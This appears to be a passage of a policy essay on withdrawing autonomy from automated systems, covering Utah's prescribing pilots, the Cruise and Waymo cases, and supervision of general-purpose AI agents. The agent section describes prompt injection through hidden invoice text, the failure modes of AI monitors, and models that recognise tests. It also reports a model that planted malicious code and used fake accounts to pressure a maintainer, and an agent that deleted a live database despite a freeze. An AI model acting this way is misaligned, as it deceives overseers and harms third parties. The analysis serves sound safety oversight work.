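| 2 | Up to 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them | Later review |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week | Later review of a sample |

The software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments for adults, and it can't treat severe acne. Acne is a sensible place to start because most errors would cause nothing worse than irritated skin or wasted money, and a doctor could then change the treatment.

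### What 100 cases can reveal

If the software makes an error in a share p of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An error made 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 cases and a 99% chance in 500. But the error is useful only if the doctor notices it. If the doctor catches a share d of errors, the chance of noticing at least one in n cases is 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. The table assumes that the doctor catches 70% of errors.

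| Error rate | Appears in 100 cases | Doctor notices one in 100 | Appears in 500 cases | Doctor notices one in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 7% | 39% | 30% |

The first stage can therefore expose software that is often wrong, but it has only about a 50% chance of exposing a 1% error rate. If the doctor notices no errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 4%. After 500 cases without a noticed error, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.9%.

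Errors that affect only a few patients are harder to find. Doctors generally advise against some acne creams during pregnancy. If one patient in 50 is pregnant and the software prescribes the wrong cream to a tenth of them, the error occurs in 0.2% of cases. It has an 18% chance of appearing in the first 100 cases and a 63% chance in the first 500. The state could find it much sooner by submitting invented cases of pregnant patients. Reviewing prescriptions won't reveal a rash that develops three weeks later, so someone has to ask patients how the treatment went.

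A regulator also has to decide how many errors are too many. If any noticed error kept the software in the first stage, software with a 0.1% error rate would pass 93% of the time, but software with a 1% rate would still pass half the time. Not every disagreement is an error, so someone has to judge whether each one was a matter of preference or a danger to the patient. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations, which could still mean three or four disagreements in the first 100 cases.

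### What moves a system forward or back

Utah had already faced this problem in an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. That pilot has three similar stages, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). When a doctor and the software disagree, reviewers use a published method to score the risk to the patient. Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it can move to the next stage.

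Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* adds that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because an error that affects 1% of renewals in one class has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 250 of them. If the 250 reviews were spread evenly over ten classes, only 25 would come from that class, and the chance would be 22%.

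In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot and asking the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't show that the second phase would be safe. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. The state can change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks, but it gave no figure for them in its reply to the board.

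Publishing the figures in advance would be better. For example, one serious error could send the software straight back to prior approval, while a few minor ones might only prolong the current stage. Without such a rule, a company and a regulator that both want the pilot to succeed can explain away each error as it comes.

A system should also return to supervision for a while after a software update. Suppose Nolla's software writes 200 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. The software would write ten wrong prescriptions a week, and the doctor would have a 51% chance of noticing at least one in the weekly sample. If doctors instead checked every prescription after an update, they would have a 64% chance of noticing an error on the first day.

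Utah is now drafting a law on such systems for 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. The first stage of the acne pilot meets this definition, but the later stages don't. The draft is right not to count them, because a doctor who reads a prescription the day after it's issued can't stop the patient from using it that first night.

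### California's permits and the federal rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in three stages.

| Permit | Who supervises | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver in the car | Driver training and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | Tests in the planned operating domain, a link to the car, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
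| Deployment | Remote staff, under the company's own arrangements | Test results, and a guarantee that the car can't drive itself outside its operating domain |

A taxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a self-driving car could easily finish a stage without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. The test is better at revealing frequent mistakes, such as stopping in the wrong place. Strong evidence on injuries has to come after deployment, so the DMV must be able to revoke a permit.

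The federal government has no equivalent stages. It sets standards for how manufacturers build cars, and manufacturers certify that they comply. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. The agency plans to consult the public first and finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

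Passing a test on stopping for school buses would be a useful condition for removing a car's driver. Companies could tune their software to a fixed test, so NHTSA should vary the scenes. It should also repeat the tests after major updates.

NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no person will ever drive. A car without pedals can't go back to testing with a driver, so if its software turns out to be unsafe, the company can only restrict where it goes or park it. Companies should keep enough cars with driver controls to test software fixes.

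### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

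Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. No one from Cruise pointed out the dragging at the meeting, although more than 100 employees already knew of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

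On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with drivers. The company stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later, then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis in December 2024.

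Suspending all driverless operation was proportionate. A taxi could have dragged someone after a crash on any street, so closing one area wouldn't have removed the danger. The DMV also depended on Cruise to report what its cars did, and it no longer had reason to trust those reports.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo lost much less. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much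 priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The updates didn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

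On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, though the order became public only on 17 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states too, but its taxis continued on ordinary streets. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. Freeway driving has in effect returned to the first stage, while street driving remains at the last.

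Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. A software recall usually means an update, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage. The table lists Waymo's recalls from the past year related to these problems, and one for flooding.

| Date | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 | A narrower operating domain at first |
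| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed on 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No repair yet, so the cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each November recall, and Hale (2026) gives the same figure in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but that number is from the June filing.

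The recall about police directions followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

### Why a good average didn't protect the freeway service

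Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets, but the company's published comparison leaves out freeways. Even if freeways were included, a serious problem there might barely change the average. Suppose freeways made up 5% of Waymo's miles and its cars had 4 injury crashes per million miles on them. Its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.84 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 3.77 on ordinary streets. But its freeway rate would be higher than that human rate, even though people crash less per mile on freeways than on streets.

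Road workers are also a small group who get no benefit from the ride. Eleven entries in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one entry in 100 hit a worker, Waymo's cars would hit about one worker a year. Nobody knows the real chance. Waymo's cars have hit no workers so far, but this is weak evidence that the entries are safe, because even if one in 100 hit a worker, there would be a 90% chance that 11 entries would hit no one.

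The DMV's decision to ban Waymo from freeways but not from streets was proportionate. The DMV could have tried something narrower, such as banning freeway trips at night, when crews often close lanes. But Waymo had already tried narrower measures in April and June, and its cars continued to enter closed lanes. The best argument against the ban is that some passengers will drive themselves on the freeway instead, and may crash more often than Waymo would. That argument is weaker because Waymo has not published evidence that it is safer than people on freeways.

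The order is weaker on how Waymo can return to freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV hasn't published a numerical standard for this. It could, for example, require the cars to encounter about 3,000 varied lane closures without wrongly entering a closed lane, which would show with 95% confidence that they do so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Waymo could collect some of these encounters with specialists in the car and simulate the rest. The DMV should choose the simulated scenes so that Waymo can't practise them beforehand.

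### Did the school-bus fix work?

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars were already programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. As a result of the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November.

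Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the company's fix was adequate. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. If cars passed 12 buses in the two months before the fix and 20 in the following year, most incidents would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 72%. NHTSA needs to divide the incidents in each period by the number of stopped buses the cars met, and to separate the incidents by cause. In January 2026, for example, a remote assistant wrongly cleared a car to pass a bus, an error that no change to the braking software would have prevented.

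Still, NHTSA could have learned early whether the fix worked. Before the fix, police or schools were issuing about 1.7 citations a week. If nothing had changed, the chance of two school weeks without a citation would have been about 3%. A regulator should therefore check a fix within weeks of its release and restrict the system if the incidents continue. With school buses, the regulator could keep the cars away from schools while the buses are running. Austin's school district asked Waymo for something similar in November 2025, and Waymo declined.

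### What withdrawal depends on

A regulator can withdraw a system's independence only if it learns about failures. Companies usually learn first because their cars record everything. Waymo's own monitoring, for example, found the first school-bus incident. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and one such report prompted the investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But Waymo's cars entered closed lanes without crashing, so a rule that covers only crashes could miss a similar problem. The DMV should also require companies to report serious near misses.

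Operators must also lose more by hiding a failure than by reporting it. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties over its incomplete reports, including $500,000 after it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Those penalties were trivial next to the $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing the permits was a much stronger deterrent.

Someone must also have clear authority to act. California's DMV can restrict or suspend a permit immediately. In Utah the power is shared. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant permission for a pilot only together with the agency that regulates the industry. The office's aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it has a reason to keep a struggling pilot going. The medical board has no such conflict,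 but it can only advise. Utah could improve this by letting the board pause a pilot for 30 days while the state reviews the evidence. Federal regulators may also have authority. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and that it is unclear whether Nolla's software needed federal approval as a medical device.

A system needs a safe way to stop. Cruise's taxi dragged the woman because it pulled over after the crash, which is usually the safe response but was wrong with a person underneath. Waymo can easily stop using freeways because its cars can take other roads. A prescribing system can stop accepting new patients within minutes, but a doctor has to take over the patients it is already treating.

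Finally, independence can be withdrawn only if people can still do the work. If software renews 2,000 prescriptions a week and a clinician can renew 200, a clinic needs ten clinicians to replace the software. A clinic that has dismissed them can't switch the software off without leaving patients short of medicine, and its managers will be tempted to overlook errors. A clinic could instead have its own staff handle a tenth of the renewals and arrange in advance to borrow more clinicians. This costs more than automating everything, but the staff stay in practice, and their results provide an up-to-date benchmark for the software.

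## Applying the tests to general-purpose AI agents

A driverless taxi does one job, and its maker can state where and when the taxi may do it. A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system built on a language model that carries out varied tasks with software tools. The same agent might repair a website and then answer complaints, so nobody can define its operating domain in advance. This makes every test harder to apply, but an assessor can still test each of the agent's powers.

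Suppose an online shop lets an agent read the shop's files, change its website's code, email customers and pay suppliers' invoices. On a typical day the agent reads 1,600 files, makes 200 code changes, sends 150 emails and pays 50 invoices.

### Powers that are dangerous together

Reading files can be risky if the agent can also send emails, even though reading changes nothing and looks like the safest of the four. A fraudster could send the shop an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to email out the customer list, which programmers call *prompt injection*. The agent needs both powers to leak the list, because it has to read the list before it can send it.

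An assessor should therefore check pairs of powers as well as single ones. Four powers make six pairs. The riskiest is probably code and payments, because an agent that can edit the payment software could raise its own spending limit. The programmer Simon Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

The shop can separate some of these powers. One agent could read incoming invoices and pass only the supplier's number, the amount and the date to a second agent that makes payments. A fraudster could still get a wrong amount through, but couldn't fit an instruction into a field that accepts only numbers.

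### How people supervise agents now

None of the shop's four tasks needs a decision within seconds. An invoice due in 30 days can wait until the afternoon for a person's approval. But approving all 2,000 daily actions would take a person almost 17 hours, even at 30 seconds each. If the shop grouped the code changes into ten releases, spending 15 minutes on each release and four minutes on each invoice would take a person just under six hours, leaving little time for the emails.

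The best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from programmers. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and Anthropic thinks many users click by reflex.

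The 97% figure doesn't prove that, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a careful reviewer would also approve about 97% of them. A better test would be to plant some dangerous commands and count how many of them users refuse. Still, a programmer can face hundreds of these security decisions a day, and research on human attention suggests that few people could take each one seriously.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a 2026 Anthropic study which found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent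 run and step in when something goes wrong.

If that is right, experienced users are switching from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. But we can't tell from the number of interruptions how many errors users missed. Some users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

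Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Steering can mean explaining what to build or catching mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how often people improved the result. Still, a company with some of the best AI in the world made only about one code change in eight without a person's help.

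### Limits the agent can't edit

The shop can limit payments much as a trading firm limits orders. Separate payment software could pay only suppliers on an approved list and cap what the agent spends without approval at $250 per invoice and $2,000 a day. Limits on emails are less useful because software can easily count recipients but can't reliably detect whether the agent has promised a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

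Limits on code matter most because an agent that can change any code may be able to remove the other limits. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A stored copy made it possible to recover the data. The company behind the agent then separated test data from live data automatically. The shop should likewise have its agent work on a copy of the website, and keep the payment limits on a system that the agent can't log in to.

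Thousands of companies may use agents built on the same model, so wording that misleads one agent may mislead many. If a fraudster took the full $2,000 a day from 1,000 shops, they would get $2 million in a day, although no shop would lose more than it had planned for. The shops' banks could spot the pattern more easily than any one shop. The model's supplier could also change it for everyone at once, so the shop should test each new version before giving it access to real money.

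### Why a clean record proves less than it does for cars

The shop could compare its agent with its staff by giving both the same 500 invoices. That would be a fair benchmark for paying invoices, but it would provide almost no evidence about how the agent answers an angry customer.

An agent's record may also mislead because a language model may learn to recognise tests, without anyone intending it, and behave differently when it detects one. This problem hardly arises for cars. A Waymo taxi cannot detect that a regulator is counting its crashes. Volkswagen's diesel cars did reduce their emissions during official tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to do so.

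In one test before its release in November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and appears in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests and the agent does nothing wrong. Normally, that would show with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. But if the agent considered in 960 of the tests whether they were real, only 40 tests would show how it behaves when the question doesn't come up, and 40 clean tests can't rule out a misbehavior rate of 7%. The other 960 still provide some evidence, since an agent can wonder whether a test is real and still behave as it always does. But the test results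 alone don't show how much to discount them.

Improvements in test results are hard to interpret when a model may be able to tell it is being tested. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits far less often than Mythos 5, an earlier model, but it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Possible reasons are better training and greater awareness of evaluation, but only better training would make an agent safer in a real shop.

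A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the evaluation. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation. They are right, so bad behaviour in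 a test should be a stronger reason to withhold independence than good behaviour is to grant it.

The shop can get better evidence by checking a random sample of the agent's real work afterwards, without any sign in the task that someone will check it. It should also set limits that contain the damage if the agent behaves worse than it did in tests.

### A setting for each power

Paying a supplier or confirming a delivery date doesn't morally require a human decision. The agent doesn't need legal standing either, because the shop would usually have to pay for the agent's mistakes, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's. The settings can therefore depend on what supervision would achieve.

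| Power | What the agent may do alone | What a person must approve | Limits outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Read the files it needs for the current task | Access to payroll or other sensitive records | No access to other folders or to passwords; a log of every file it opens |
| Change code | Write and test code on a copy of the website | Releases that affect logins, payments or customer records | No direct access to the live website; automatic return to the old version after a fault |
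| Email customers | Answer routine questions, such as when a parcel will arrive | Refund offers, legal complaints and mass emails | Replies only to customers who have written in; no attachments; a ten-minute delay before sending |
| Pay invoices | Pay up to $250 if the invoice matches an order and a delivery | Larger payments, new suppliers and changed bank details | Approved suppliers only; $2,000 a day |

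The agent has the most freedom when it reads files and writes code on the copy, because mistakes there stay inside the shop. A minor change, such as a new font, could also go live without approval if it passes automatic tests and software shows it to 1% of visitors first. A $2 review breaks even on an invoice of about $286, slightly above the $250 limit.

A wrong delivery date might cost the shop $20 in apologies and vouchers. At the same 1% error rate and 70% catch rate, reviewing a routine email would save only 14 cents on average, so the shop should check a sample afterwards instead. If a fault made 10% of the emails wrong, someone who read ten of the 150 sent each day would have about a 52% chance of noticing on the first day and 89% within three days. That delay is acceptable for delivery dates but not for refund offers, which the shop may have to honour.

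A person should confirm new bank details by calling the supplier on a number the shop already has. Checking the details against the email that announced them would be useless, because a fraudster could have written that email.

### Supervision by another AI system

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model judges whether a command is safe to run, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026. The company reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more batches of code changes, though busy teams may have been more likely to adopt it.

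Willison considers auto mode better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Suppose the shop used a monitor that had the same miss rate and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, and that two of the agent's 2,000 daily actions were harmful. A person would then have about 22 flagged actions to review each day, which would take less than two hours at five minutes each. That is far more realistic than approving all 2,000. But the monitor would still miss one harmful action every four or five days, so the shop would still need its limits on payments and code.

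Using one AI agent to monitor another is now typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reads the other agent's actions and the reasoning that agent writes while planning them. The monitor never gets bored, but it may share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem cites research in which AI models recognised their own work and rated it more favourably than people did.

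Choosing a monitor from a different company helps, but less than one might hope. In an experiment that Ghanem describes, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus had coding agents built on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Some of the remaining failures occurred because several versions went wrong together, often where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous. If the shop tells its agent to "keep customers happy", the agent and its monitor might both treat this as permission for a $500 refund.

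A hidden instruction that misleads the agent could also mislead an AI monitor that reads the same email. Ordinary software is more reliable for the checks it can do. For example, a program that compares an invoice's account number with the one on file doesn't interpret the rest of the invoice, so the wording there can't change the result.

The reasoning that monitors read may also become less informative. AISI found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

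A second monitor watching the first would catch some of its errors, but somebody would still have to decide what the monitors should block. Ghanem argues that people must keep three jobs: deciding what the system is for, answering for what it does and being able to stop it from outside. None of these involves approving individual actions, so the shop's owner could do all three without reading 150 emails a day.

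### Whether to refuse such agents altogether

Mitchell and colleagues' argument against systems that write and run their own code applies directly to the shop's agent, though it has little bearing on trading software or taxis. If the shop blocks email attachments, for example, the agent might write a script that uploads the file to a website instead. Mythos 5's fake accounts show that this risk is real. The assessor's list of decisions will therefore always be incomplete, which is the best argument for requiring a person to approve everything such an agent does.

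The best reply is that people won't read all those requests carefully, so the requests would slow the company down and give it little protection. Claude Code also has a setting that turns off every permission request, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. A programmer who is tired of clicking may choose it, so a rule meant to maximise supervision could leave an agent unsupervised.

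Never letting AI agents work independently would also sacrifice useful work. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems searched software for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody knew about. The average cost was about $152 per task.

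Both sides have a point, but they mostly worry about different actions. An agent searching for flaws in a sealed-off copy of a program can do little damage, and a person who approved each step would mainly slow it down. An agent that could alter its own permissions or switch off its monitor would make every other safeguard unreliable. Companies should not give agents that power, but should let them act independently within limits they can't change. This rule is narrower than a ban on agents that write code, but the limits have to cover the network as well as the email program, or the upload script would get around them.

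### When to give an agent more autonomy

Ghanem's framework sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action. An agent may act with full autonomy only if the action can be undone quickly and automatically, an error would do little harm, something independent of the agent can check the result, and attackers have little influence over what the agent reads. If one of these conditions is not met, the agent may still act alone within preset limits, as long as a person can stop it and review a sample of its actions. Actions that are harmful or hard to undo need approval in advance if there is time for it.

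Testing code on the shop's sealed copy could meet all four conditions. Paying a $40 invoice fails two of them, because money is hard to recover and anyone can send the shop a fake invoice. The framework would require approval, even though a $2 review would save only 28 cents on average. Ghanem designed it for software security, where one small breach can lead to a large one. He lets each organisation decide what counts as a high or low risk. For small payments under a firm daily cap, the cost calculation is a better guide.

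*Graduated autonomy* relies more on experience. People relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, much as Utah does with its prescribing software. Singapore's guidance on agents focuses approval on actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and on any others the user specifies. Basing approval largely on an agent's record lets people adjust when the agent turns out better or worse than expected, which a fixed rule doesn't. But an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test could earn independence it shouldn't have. Ghanem's conditions are less vulnerable to this, because a payment is just as hard to recover whatever the agent's record.

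In November 2026, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, said that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for their AI systems, whether they built or bought them (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). A firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and what controls would work in real time and under stress. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

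The FCA's approach gives managers a strong reason to be careful, but no way to tell when an agent has earned more freedom. The law firm A&O Shearman similarly concludes from the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance, that firms must decide for themselves whether a person approves actions beforehand, supervises the work or reviews only the exceptions. Although the shop isn't a financial firm, its bank is, and the FCA has asked such firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and who would be liable if they did.

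The three approaches work best together. Suppose the shop wants to raise its agent's limit from $250 to $1,000 per invoice. Under Ghanem's conditions, it would first make sure that separate software matches each invoice to an order and a delivery. It would then check the agent's record. At the same catch rate, skipping a $2 review of a $1,000 payment makes sense only if the agent gets fewer than about 0.29% of payments wrong. To be 95% confident of that, the shop would need about 1,050 correct invoices in a row, which would take 21 days at 50 a day. Following the FCA's example, it should also name a manager who will be accountable for the higher limit, and find out what would happen if 500 fake invoices arrived at once. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop should return to the $250 limit and restart the count of correct invoices.
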